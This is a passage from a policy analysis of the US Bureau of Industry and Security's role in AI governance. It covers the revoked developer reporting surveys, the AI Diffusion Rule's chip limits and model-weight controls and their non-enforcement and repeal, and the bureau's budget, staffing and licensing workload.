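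The quarterly reports raised a separate difficulty because they would have continued for as long as a company trained large models, whereas BIS's surveys normally lead to a study and then end. BIS could answer that section 705 allows the president to require reports and records as well as studies, and gives the president discretion over what is necessary or appropriate.

Trump revoked the order before any court decided the question. BIS would probably have won a case about the first survey, which asked a small number of companies for information and did not restrict what they could build. An indefinite series of reports with an open-ended fourth subject would have been harder to defend, especially after the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute in *Loper Bright* (2024).

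BIS's prediction about military demand has held up well. In June 2026, Trump directed national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### What BIS could have done with the answers

Even if a company had reported that its model gave expert help with a biological weapon, BIS could not have used its survey power to stop the training, order better safeguards or block the release. It could have alerted the White House and other departments. BIS promises not to share individual answers outside the government, which seems to allow sharing them within it.

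BIS itself planned to use the information to decide whether the government should stimulate the development of certain models, which models were secure enough for defense products, and whether developers' safeguards against theft and misuse were adequate. The answers might also have helped its export-control staff, who used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the January 2025 control on model weights.

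The proposed rule relied on written questions, although BIS had stronger means of checking the answers. Section 705 also allows sworn testimony and inspections of records and premises, so officials could in principle have visited an American data center without needing a foreign government's consent, as they do for visits abroad.

Most of the technical expertise was supposed to come from NIST, which housed the new US AI Safety Institute. NIST made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after release, which let its testers examine the models directly. These agreements were voluntary and, as the Congressional Research Service points out, did not include all the frontier companies. The BIS survey would have required answers from any American developer above the limit, but BIS would have seen only what the developers wrote.

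NIST's guidance might have given every developer the same tests, and BIS could have required the results. The order's item on red-team results referred to NIST's guidance, but BIS left out that reference when it copied the item into its proposed rule. BIS also did not explain whether the institute's testers would see the reports or help write the questions.

### After the revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, he signed Executive Order 14179, directing officials to review everything the government had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy of promoting American dominance in AI.

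The revocation ended the instruction to survey AI developers, but BIS could still send them another survey under Section 705 and the 2012 delegation, which both predate Biden's order, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Defense Production Act. The survey would need a purpose connected to the national defense, and under its own regulation BIS could not ask for information if the government already had adequate data on it.

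Trump's later orders have not restored the duty. A December 2025 order (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025) has a section headed "Federal Reporting and Disclosure Standard". It directs the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, to consider adopting a standard that would override conflicting state laws, and it gives BIS no role.

The closest successor to the surveys is Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It created a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities instead of a computing threshold. The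 Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency run the system and consult the Commerce Department through NIST. The order does not mention BIS.

Officials in this system can examine a model, which BIS's survey would not have allowed. But they may hear about it only when it is nearly ready, and a developer can refuse to take part. Trump's order also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system. He wrote in mid-October that the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking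 abilities, which suggests that developers may feel more pressure to cooperate than "voluntary" implies.

Executive Order 14434 of September 2026, which introduced the term "super intelligence", does not require developers to report anything either. Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that the order starts work on a new legal definition of the term. A broader definition could matter if Congress used it in a law that requires reporting.

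Members of Congress and advocacy groups have proposed new duties for developers. In August 2026, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act, an AI bill, and wanted to add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). BIS had not specifically asked about this in its 2024 rule, though the rule's open-ended fourth subject would probably have allowed the question.

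## The AI Diffusion Rule: a worldwide licensing system that was never enforced

In its last week in office, the Biden administration gave BIS a much bigger role in AI policy abroad than the surveys under Executive Order 14110 had given it at home. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on January 13, 2025, and required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country. Exporters had until May 15 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS left the text in its regulations for another 18 months.

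### Three groups of countries

BIS required a license for every destination but exempted many buyers based on where they and their ultimate parent companies were headquartered. The text of the rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), lists 18 favored partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based in these places could receive chips there without a license after signing a certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips on to companies from elsewhere. BIS kept its presumption of denial for license applications involving China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries. The remaining countries, including India, Poland, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, were in a middle group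 with numerical limits.

BIS set those limits in total processing performance (TPP). An H100 scores 15,824, so the limit for a country and the limit for a small order convert as follows:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,924 H100s per country

26,900,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 1,699 H100s per buyer per year

A buyer in the middle group could receive the smaller amount each calendar year without a license, and those chips did not count toward the country's limit. All companies with the same ultimate parent shared one allowance. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which rounds the figure to 1,700, the overwhelming majority of chip orders are smaller than this.

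Anyone who wanted more had to apply for a license. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for a country since the start of 2025 reached that country's limit, which was to last through 2027. Once the limit was reached, BIS would deny further applications. A government could get its limit raised, up to double, by giving the United States assurances about export controls and security.

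Large data-center operators could avoid the country limits by applying for one of two kinds of approved status. Companies from the United States and the 18 partners could become "universal validated end users", which let them build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. Such a company could keep at most 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the favored countries, and at most 7 percent in any single country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore put up to 250,000 of them in the middle group, including up to 70,000 in Malaysia.

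Companies from the middle group could apply to be "national validated end users", with a separate allowance for each country where they operated. The allowance started at 633 million TPP, or about 40,000 H100s, and rose to 5.064 billion, or about 320,000, in 2027. These chips did not count toward the country limit either. By then, a country with two such operators could have had about 640,000 H100s from them and another 50,000 under its own limit. The country limit mainly restricted companies that had not accepted BIS's security standards, which gave them a reason to do so.

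### The control on model weights

The rule also created ECCN 4E091, a control-list entry for the weights of advanced closed models. According to Perkins Coie, BIS decided that the computation used in training was a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. It set the starting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the figure from Biden's executive order.

The rule required a license to send such weights to any country, and BIS would presume denial if the recipient was based outside the United States and the 18 partners. Companies based inside that group could store weights in most of the world without a license if the facility met certain security standards. An American developer could have run its model from its own data center in Poland, but probably could not have sold the weights to a Polish company. Companies based in the United States or a partner country could also let their permanent employees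 of any nationality work with the weights.

BIS extended the control to weights produced abroad with American-controlled chips. Read literally, the rule would have required an Indian company that trained a large enough model on Nvidia chips in India to get an American license before sending the weights to another Indian company. The first company could have avoided the requirement by publishing the model.

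The threshold was also meant to rise as published models improved. BIS did not control a closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the capability of the best published model. For example, if matching that model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would be exempt even though it exceeded the original threshold. The regulation did not limit this comparison to American models, so a Chinese developer could have loosened the control by publishing a very good model.

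The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) described this exemption as covering closed models "less powerful than the most advanced open-weight models". But the regulation compared the number of operations used to train models, not their capabilities. A developer with unusually efficient training methods could have built a closed model better than any open-weight model and still stayed under the raised threshold.

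### The work of running the system

To run the system, BIS would have had to count chips country by country. It planned to add up the TPP on each license and publish the totals on a dashboard, which its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* page describes. Exporters would have had to submit a purchase order with each application and apply separately for each country. Licenses would generally have lasted one year instead of four.

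The country limit was supposed to apply to the "installed base", meaning the chips in place in a country, but BIS was going to calculate the installed base from licenses. A license to replace a thousand broken chips would have counted against the country's limit as if the chips were additional. If smugglers had moved a thousand chips across a border, the dashboard would not have changed.

BIS would have known less about small orders. The rule required buyers to certify that they were within the yearly allowance, and exporters to email BIS a copy of the certificate within 30 days of the shipment. Exporters also had to notify BIS before shipments of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. A smuggler with ten companies under ten nominal owners could have ordered almost 17,000 H100s a year this way, but BIS would have received the companies' names. Before the rule, it generally did not learn about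 sales to a country such as Malaysia.

BIS also had to vet the operators that wanted approved status. Applicants, their parents and subsidiaries, and their staff in their professional capacities could have no ties to the militaries or military intelligence services of embargoed countries. Operators had to report investments from those countries. Small stakes in companies traded on a favored country's stock exchange were exempt, but only up to 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower, so the limit for a company worth $100 billion was 0.001 percent. For the universal status, BIS aimed to decide complete applications within 30 days.

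The rule required approved data centers to meet the security standards behind FedRAMP High, the strictest of the US government's regular certifications for cloud services, and to have accredited outside assessors confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and each site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. Applicants for national status also had to explain how they would verify that chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to reach nearby secure servers.

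Some of the standards required judgments about AI systems in particular. For example, an operator had to work out how fast each connection to a controlled model could send out data. If the speed would let someone copy the weights in six months or less, the operator could allow access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For weights that take up one terabyte, the dividing line is:

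10¹² bytes ÷ 15,768,000 seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

A text chatbot with a few hundred simultaneous users could send out data at about that speed. Anyone checking the operator's work would have needed to understand how its service was built.

Finally, BIS had to judge models, because applying the rising threshold meant identifying the best published model and estimating what it would take to match it. The regulation referred to "widely used benchmarks" without naming any. One passage required developers to compare models by an "aggregate" of these benchmarks and another by an "average", which could have given different results. Developers could classify their own models, relying on BIS guidance or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, according to the National Law Review. They could also ask BIS for a ruling.

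The Diffusion Rule went well beyond classifying goods. An exporter can classify an H100 from its datasheet, and every H100 gets the same classification. Under the rule, however, whether a company in Warsaw could buy one might depend on how many chips other Polish companies had already bought, who owned the buyer, and how well it guarded its building. A control on a model could lapse because another developer had published a better one. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* suggests that the rule was perhaps the "most ambitious exercise of technological statecraft in modern history".

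### Why the Biden administration wanted it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened the rule by citing intelligence and homeland security assessments that AI could support military operations, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction. It also acknowledged that AI could bring large benefits, such as better access to health care and education, if responsible companies ran the models under secure conditions. This reasoning is closer to an AI safety argument than BIS's reasoning for its October 2022 rule, which was mostly about China's armed forces.

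Officials also wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries, which the earlier rules had not prevented, and to decide where companies would build the next generation of data centers. Jake Sullivan, then the national security advisor, said in the BIS release that the rule "ensures frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". The White House wanted the world's AI to run on "American rails" without moving the technology offshore. Approved operators could therefore run finished models in the middle group of countries but needed permission to train a model covered by 4E091 there.

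A license requirement aimed only at Chinese buyers could not have achieved that second aim. An American cloud company could still have built its largest training center in the Persian Gulf, where energy and money were plentiful, without involving any Chinese customer. Officials had reason to care about this if they were right that control over the most capable models would matter greatly to national security. They had less reason if American companies would have kept most of their training in the United States anyway.

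### The objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for nearly all of the American chip industry's revenue, wanted the administration to rethink the whole rule and complained that BIS had written it without formal industry consultation. The White House pointed to ten months of "engagements" with companies, members of Congress and allies. Both accounts can be true, because BIS spoke to companies but did not publish a draft for them to comment on.

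Its best objections concerned the country limits. India and Luxembourg had the same limit. The limits were fixed for three years, although the TPP of some members' products had risen almost fourfold in two years. A limit that allowed 49,900 of Nvidia's H100s would allow only about 21,900 B200s, at 36,000 TPP each. Companies would also have had a reason to apply early and request more than they needed, to use up a country's allowance before their competitors could.

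Two of the association's other points are weaker. It warned that a single large cloud company could use up a country's whole limit, but BIS said in its published answers that chips for approved operators did not count toward the limit, so this could have happened only with a company that lacked approval. The association also argued that BIS would count the same chips repeatedly as they moved between factories in different countries. But BIS was going to count only licensed chips, and the rule's Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception let private companies ship chips for production without a license. The association's objection that this exception did not cover repairs is stronger.

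The association also expected the system for approved operators to create "a global oligopoly" of large cloud companies at the expense of smaller ones. A large company could have spread the cost of compliance over many data centers and placed chips abroad in proportion to its size, while a small one would have had to meet the same security standards or compete for the destination country's remaining allowance. Oracle opposed the rule even though it was a large cloud company.

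Some allied governments also objected, according to Morrison Foerster. The list of favored countries left out 19 of NATO's 32 members (the association counted more than twenty) and 17 of the European Union's 27. The rule put Poland and Czechia in the same group as countries that had no alliance with the United States. BIS said it had chosen partners that prevented the diversion of technology and had an AI industry that would serve shared interests. Those criteria may explain the choice of Taiwan and South Korea, but the rule had no published score or test to show an excluded government what it lacked. BIS already had lists of low-risk countries, groups A:5 and A:6, and the association saw no reason to create another.

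Chipmakers also doubted that BIS had the resources to administer the rule. This objection is serious even for someone who shares the rule's aims. If BIS had fallen behind in approving operators, legitimate companies would have remained subject to the country limits and lost their incentive to meet the security standards.

### A rule ended by press release

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. It called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The webpage version of the statement said the department had "announced" the rescission, while the PDF version said it had "initiated" one. Neither version changed the regulations, which still required a license for every destination.

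BIS could have avoided this problem by repealing the rule with a short notice in the Federal Register, or at least postponing the compliance date, since ECRA exempts the agency from the usual comment process. Officials may have wanted to publish the repeal and the replacement together, which would have been reasonable if the replacement had been nearly ready.

A draft rule surfaced nine months later, on February 26, 2026, when the department sent it to the White House office that reviews regulations, under the title "AI Action Plan Implementation". The department withdrew the draft on March 13 without announcing another, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *US Commerce Department Withdraws AI Chip Export Rule* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The department had denied that it was bringing back Biden's system. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*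 contrasts the draft with the Diffusion Rule, which never required buyers to invest in American AI infrastructure. This suggests that the draft would have asked some buyers to do so.

The administration had already made such demands in its 2025 deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and it later exempted approved Emirati buyers from licensing. Under the Diffusion Rule, both countries would have been in the middle group, with the same limits and security standards as India or Poland. Negotiation let officials adjust the terms for each country and get something in return, but other governments could not tell from the Emirati deal what they would have to do to get the same treatment.

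Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, about the legal status of the May 2025 announcement. In a decision issued on May 12, 2026, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, GAO concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they can take effect, and Commerce had not submitted this one.

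Commerce replied that it had only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion while it worked on a repeal. It compared the announcement to earlier changes in enforcement priorities, such as a 2018 Justice Department memo on prosecuting people who entered the country illegally. GAO's lawyers answered that the memo had left immigrants' legal obligations unchanged, whereas Commerce had set aside a whole set of license requirements for everyone. They also quoted Commerce's own claim that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with calling it an internal matter.

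GAO could not force Commerce to enforce the Diffusion Rule, but its lawyers had confirmed that the rule was still legally in effect. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their sales against it. The government has five years to bring a case under ECRA, so a later administration could in theory penalize a sale that BIS said in 2025 it would not pursue, though the exporter could cite that announcement in its defense. Pillsbury also mentioned General Prohibition 10, which forbids companies to deal with goods they know were exported illegally. It could affect even a company that only repaired servers exported in violation of the rule.

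### Chinese companies outside China

On May 31, 2026, Commerce said in guidance that it would enforce the license requirement for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips went to a subsidiary elsewhere. BIS had first imposed this requirement in October 2023, but by 2026 it was no longer clear which part of the regulations contained it.

The Diffusion Rule had caused the confusion. It required a license for the strongest data-center chips, those in 3A090.a, regardless of destination or buyer. This made a separate provision for Chinese companies in places such as Singapore unnecessary for those chips, so the rule narrowed the old provision to cover only the weaker chips in 3A090.b and high-bandwidth memory. When Commerce stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement four months later, it did not restore the old provision.

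Suppose a dealer in early 2026 wanted to sell H100s to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. If the dealer followed the regulations as printed, it needed a license. But it also needed one to sell large numbers of H100s to an ordinary Singaporean company, which BIS plainly did not intend. If the dealer ignored the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, as Commerce had invited exporters to do, the remaining rules required a license for weaker chips but not for H100s. To reach the result BIS wanted, the dealer had to assume that the 2023 provision still applied, even though BIS had replaced its text.

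Critics blamed the Commerce Department. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* traces the loophole to the May 2025 announcement and reports that nobody knew how many chips had gone through it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favors tighter controls, argued that Commerce had partially suspended the controls on Chinese firms and that American companies seemed to have sold them chips "illicitly" (FDD 2026). These two charges are hard to reconcile, because the sellers had a good defense if Commerce had suspended the requirement. If it had not, the main failure was enforcement.

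Officials denied that there had been a gap. The May guidance treated the license requirement as already existing. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that "at present" such sales needed a license, and it called its new control on remote access "a logical extension of existing controls". BIS has a fair point, because it had never announced that Chinese subsidiaries could buy freely, and a careful exporter would have asked. But the strongest basis for the requirement in the text of the regulations was the Diffusion Rule, which the department had told exporters it would not enforce.

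The guidance neither made data centers stop using the chips nor cut off maintenance. If BIS had regarded the past sales as clear violations, General Prohibition 10 would ordinarily have made that maintenance risky. BIS's leniency suggests that officials either doubted they could win such cases or thought it unfair to bring them. The confusion most benefited companies willing to take the risk, since a cautious seller would have turned the orders down.

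### The repeal and what BIS kept

The official record of the Diffusion Rule lists 67 public comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), and the government's regulatory agenda later listed the rule under the heading "Rescinding". On November 19, 2026, BIS repealed most of it, including the worldwide license requirement, the country limits and the entry for model weights. The rule that made the repeal also restricted remote access by Chinese companies.

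It kept two parts of the Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster points out. The first is the exception for manufacturing. Without it, BIS might have had to license chips shipped to a packaging plant or warehouse in Malaysia or another country newly under a license requirement. The second is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. BIS needs that scope to apply the new remote-access control to chips made in Taiwan, whatever country the data center is in.

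## Staff, money and tools

The Diffusion Rule would have required BIS to count chips in most of the world, check the security of data centers and compare AI models. BIS issued the rule in January 2025, when Congress was holding the bureau's budget at the previous year's level. The half of the bureau that handles licensing had one more post than in 2013.

### Where the growth went

GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) covers BIS's money and staff from fiscal 2013 to fiscal 2024. (A fiscal year begins on October 1 of the previous calendar year.) Yearly funding grew by about $97 million, to $191 million. That is double the 2013 amount, or 52 percent more after inflation. Funded posts rose from 403 to 585:

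| Part of BIS | Posts, fiscal 2013 | Posts, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Export Administration (rules and licenses) | 217 | 218 |
| Export Enforcement | 171 | 247 |
| Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services | 0 | 104 |
| Management | 15 | 16 |
| Total | 403 | 585 |

More than half of the new posts went to the technology-services office, which BIS created in fiscal 2022 to keep risky foreign technology out of American supply chains. The office has done some work related to AI, as it was responsible for the 2024 proposal on foreign customers of American cloud services. But by July 2026 it was concentrating on Chinese and Russian software and hardware in cars, according to Kessler's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), the under secretary's written testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

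Much of the rest went to work on Russia. BIS received about $58 million of the $97 million in fiscal 2022 and 2023, including $22 million from an emergency law on Ukraine. GAO found that BIS spent these increases mainly on the new office and on controls against Russia. BIS used the Ukraine money to hire 57 temporary staff and later moved 56 of them into vacant permanent posts, including 30 in Export Administration.

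BIS wrote its first AI chip rules while most of its new money was going to other work. Its budget requests have no separate line for AI chip controls, so the amount it spends on them is unknown. Its work on Russia and AI also overlaps more than the budget shows, because an investigator who can trace electronics diverted to Russia can also trace Nvidia servers.

Export Administration handled a growing licensing caseload with almost no new posts. It processed 24,782 license applications in 2013, or 114 per post, and 37,943 in 2023, or 174 per post. Some of its other work shrank, including exporters' requests for an official classification, which fell by a third.

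GAO could not establish how BIS decides how many people it needs. BIS last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016, when it worked out how often its staff performed each task and how long each task took. The plan recommended staffing levels for fiscal 2018 through 2022, but BIS stopped mentioning it in its budget requests after fiscal 2017. Officials couldn't tell GAO whether anyone had used the plan after that, because the employees who had worked on it had left. They said unpredictable budgets discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead. In 2024 BIS produced a new workload assessment that it said was based on a staffing model, but it did not give GAO the model.

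### Requested, appropriated and spent

The president requests money for BIS, Congress appropriates an amount that may be very different, and BIS then commits it to salaries and contracts. In fiscal 2024 Congress appropriated $191.0 million and BIS committed $200.3 million. The difference came mostly from about $10 million left over from earlier years. Less than $1 million expired unused, according to BIS's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025). BIS was evidently able to spend what it received, but GAO counted 52 vacancies at the end of that year, with 533 of 585 posts filled.

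The later years, in millions of dollars, went as follows:

| Fiscal year | President's request | House committee | Senate committee | Final appropriation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | | | | 191, of which the administration withheld 20 |
| 2026 | 303 | 303 | 211 | 235 |
| 2027 | 450 | 450 | 414 | None by mid-November 2026 |

Congress had labeled $20 million of the 2025 money as emergency spending, which the president can decline to release. According to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025), the administration cut that amount from BIS's funding in March 2025 and asked Congress for a record increase in May. The cut left BIS with about $171 million for the year Kessler took over. That June, he told a House subcommittee that the $303 million request was the largest single investment in the bureau's history, according to Axios' *BIS head defends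 budget hike request* (2025).

The House committee proposed the full amount BIS had requested. Its Senate counterpart proposed $211 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). The final law provided $235 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee's summary. This was a 23 percent increase over the 2025 appropriation, but only 39 percent of the increase BIS had sought.

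For fiscal 2027 the president asked for $450 million and 1,077 posts for BIS. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill in May 2026 by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The close vote is little evidence of members' views on BIS, because the bill also funds NASA, the FBI and much else. The committee Democrats' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*, criticizes many of the bill's cuts but not its increase for BIS.

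The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its own bill on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year. The draft would give BIS $414,189,000, 76 percent more than in 2026. Both committees support a very large increase, but BIS cannot hire on that scale until Congress passes a final law.

### Mostly investigators

Most of the $215 million increase would go to Export Enforcement, according to Kessler's testimony. Its budget would grow from $122 million to $301 million, which accounts for 83 percent of the new money, and its posts would increase from 299 to 669. The number of enforcement officials stationed abroad would rise from 25 to 65. BIS had only 12 export control officers overseas when it prepared its 2026 request.

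Export Administration would get $11.7 million for 38 engineers and other technical experts, and $20 million for the Section 232 investigations that lead to tariffs. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* explains that the engineers would determine whether past exports had needed a license and serve as technical witnesses in criminal cases. Another law firm's summary, Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides*, describes the request as focused almost entirely on enforcement rather than licensing support. An exporter waiting for a license decision on AI chips would gain little directly from the request.

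BIS's case for more agents rests on their caseloads. In its 2026 request it gave the average as 26 cases per agent in one place and 23 in another. Agents at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations who do similar work typically handle 6 to 10. BIS had about 150 criminal investigators and asked for 193 more. If the number of cases stayed the same, the average would become:

23 × 150 ÷ 343 ≈ 10

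This only just reaches the range BIS was aiming for, and new agents would presumably find new cases. The figures for engineers are less consistent. BIS wrote that 33 technical staff supported the 150 investigators, roughly one for every five, and that it needed at least 19 more to keep a similar ratio. At one for every five, 343 investigators would need about 69 technical staff, but BIS would have had 52. A shortage of engineers could delay the investigators, who rely on them to explain to a court why a particular chip is controlled.

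Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that the additional agents in the 2027 request would pay for themselves through fines. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) puts the cost of 290 agents and 23 support specialists at nearly $152 million, or about $485,000 per person. BIS supports the claim by citing average penalties of $3.3 million per agent per year since 2012. But that average includes $1.19 billion from the Chinese telecom company ZTE in 2018 and $300 million from Seagate in 2023. In fiscal 2024, civil penalties and criminal fines totaled about $11.5 million, or $77,000 per investigator.

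Kessler testified that BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, which is probably the comparison behind the eighteen-fold increase that the Commerce and Justice Departments later claimed. BIS had no budget increase in 2025, so extra money cannot explain the jump. Tougher leadership may have contributed, and so may the timing of a few large cases, which take years to investigate. One year's total is a poor guide to the penalties that 290 new agents would bring in. Fines also go to the Treasury rather than to BIS, so Congress would still have to pay the agents' salaries.

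### Who left

Many experienced employees have left since January 2025, but there is no good public count. TTNews puts staff turnover at nearly 20 percent, and Tom's Hardware reported that the agency had lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff. A fifth of the agency's 533 employees at the end of fiscal 2024 would be about 107. Turnover includes employees the agency has replaced, so the workforce may have shrunk by less.

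In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Elizabeth Warren cited a June 2026 GAO report for a staff loss of roughly 20 percent. That figure covers the whole Commerce Department, including the Census Bureau and the National Weather Service, so it does not confirm the similar figure for BIS. Warren asked BIS how many people had left, how many of their posts it was eliminating and how many it had refilled. She also asked whether BIS still sent representatives to the Wassenaar Arrangement and three other international export-control groups and, if not, whether this was due to a lack of staff or a change of policy.

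Lawyers quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Export Control Agencies Still Issuing Subpoenas Despite Employee Departures, Lawyer Says* (2025) thought the departures had not necessarily reduced enforcement. But in May 2025 investigators could still work from existing leads and files, and the effects of lost experience may take longer to appear. What happened to the 2016 workforce plan shows that an agency can lose track even of its own analysis when the people who produced it leave.

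A small group of specialists is especially vulnerable to turnover. If the 33 technical staff who support investigations left at the same rate as everyone else, BIS lost six or seven of them. A few departures would be enough to leave BIS with nobody who had worked on the definition of an AI chip in 2022 and 2023.

### Four systems for one application

A license application passes through computer systems that do not share documents well. BIS processes it in an unclassified system called CUESS. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State receive it through USXPORTS, a classified Pentagon system, and enter their recommendations there. BIS keeps many of its reports about foreign companies on a separate classified website and, when departments disagree, sends them further material by classified email.

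BIS may have written a "Bona Fides Information Report" on how risky the Malaysian cloud operator is as a customer. An analyst at the Energy Department would not find the report attached to the application, because BIS does not upload these reports to USXPORTS. Few people at the department have access to the website that holds them, and getting access takes time. Energy officials told GAO that they may not know such a report exists.

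Some reviewers get around this by recommending that an application be denied, which sends it to the dispute committees, where every department can see more of the information. This can add weeks to a sale that nobody really opposes, and the case appears in the statistics as a policy disagreement even though the reviewer only wanted more information.

BIS agreed that no single system held everything the reviewers needed. It suggested transferring its documents automatically from CUESS to USXPORTS and creating a shared portal for classified material. It requested $3.5 million for fiscal 2025 to begin modernizing its technology, but Congress kept its appropriation at the 2024 level. BIS has made the smaller improvements it could afford. Part of the solution would also require the Pentagon to add the sharing functions to its own system.

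GAO found a second problem that better software would not solve. Defense officials identified seven licenses from which BIS had removed conditions after the departments had agreed on them. BIS acknowledged five of the cases and said the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made or did not apply to the transaction. That may be right, but Defense staff found out only when they looked up the old licenses as precedents for new ones. Much of the control over AI chip exports lies in conditions such as customer screening, so a reviewer who agreed to a sale because of a condition needs to know whether it is still in the license.

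GAO made four recommendations: write a long-term workforce plan, give reviewers access to all relevant information, consult reviewers before changing conditions, and agree on written guidance about conditions. Commerce accepted all of them in June 2025. In December it told GAO it did not plan to respond further, and GAO still listed all four as open in April 2026.

### A test of the workload

A rough calculation can show whether the loss of staff explains the slower licensing described earlier. Suppose that all 218 posts in Export Administration were filled, and that a fifth of the staff then left and were not replaced, leaving about 175 people. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) puts the 2024 figure at more than 45,000. The last column shows the number of applications open at any one time per member of staff. This is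 the number processed per day multiplied by the average number of days each took, divided by the number of staff.

| Year | Applications processed | Staff | Applications per person | Average days | Open applications per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37,943 | 218 | 174 | 38 | 18 |
| 2024 | 45,000 | 218 | 206 | 60 | 34 |
| 2025 | 30,500 | 175 | 174 | 62 | 30 |

Staff processed 174 applications per person in both 2023 and 2025, but the average processing time rose from 38 days to 62. Because the load per person was the same, the delay at first appears to be the result of management rather than staff cuts.

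That conclusion is too quick, because the table counts the applications BIS finished, and a slow office finishes fewer. The applications that arrived are a better measure of the work. Applications reportedly fell by 15 percent in 2025. If BIS kept up with demand in 2024, about 34,600 arrived on the earlier estimate, or 38,250 on the House amendment's higher total for 2024:

34,600 ÷ 175 ≈ 198 per person

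38,250 ÷ 175 ≈ 219 per person

By this measure, the load in 2025 was about as heavy as in 2024, and the average wait was about as long. The staff losses would then have cancelled out the relief BIS should have had from a quieter year.

The staff numbers are also uncertain. The figure of 218 is the number of funded posts for fiscal 2024, some of them vacant, and the table uses it for 2023 as well. It includes people who work on treaties, industry surveys and foreign investment. In 2025 Export Administration was running Section 232 investigations into cars, copper, lumber, drugs, semiconductors and other goods, so fewer of the remaining people may have been free to handle licenses. The 43-day shutdown also reduced working time. However, the figure of 175 exaggerates the loss, because it assumes that all the departures came at the start of the year and that BIS hired nobody.

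Most likely, the volume of applications caused most of the slowdown in 2024, before the departures, and the loss of staff helped keep waits long in 2025. The calculation is weaker evidence on lost expertise. Inexperienced staff should process fewer applications each, and the table shows no such fall, but they might keep up their numbers by doing the easy cases and leaving the hard ones.

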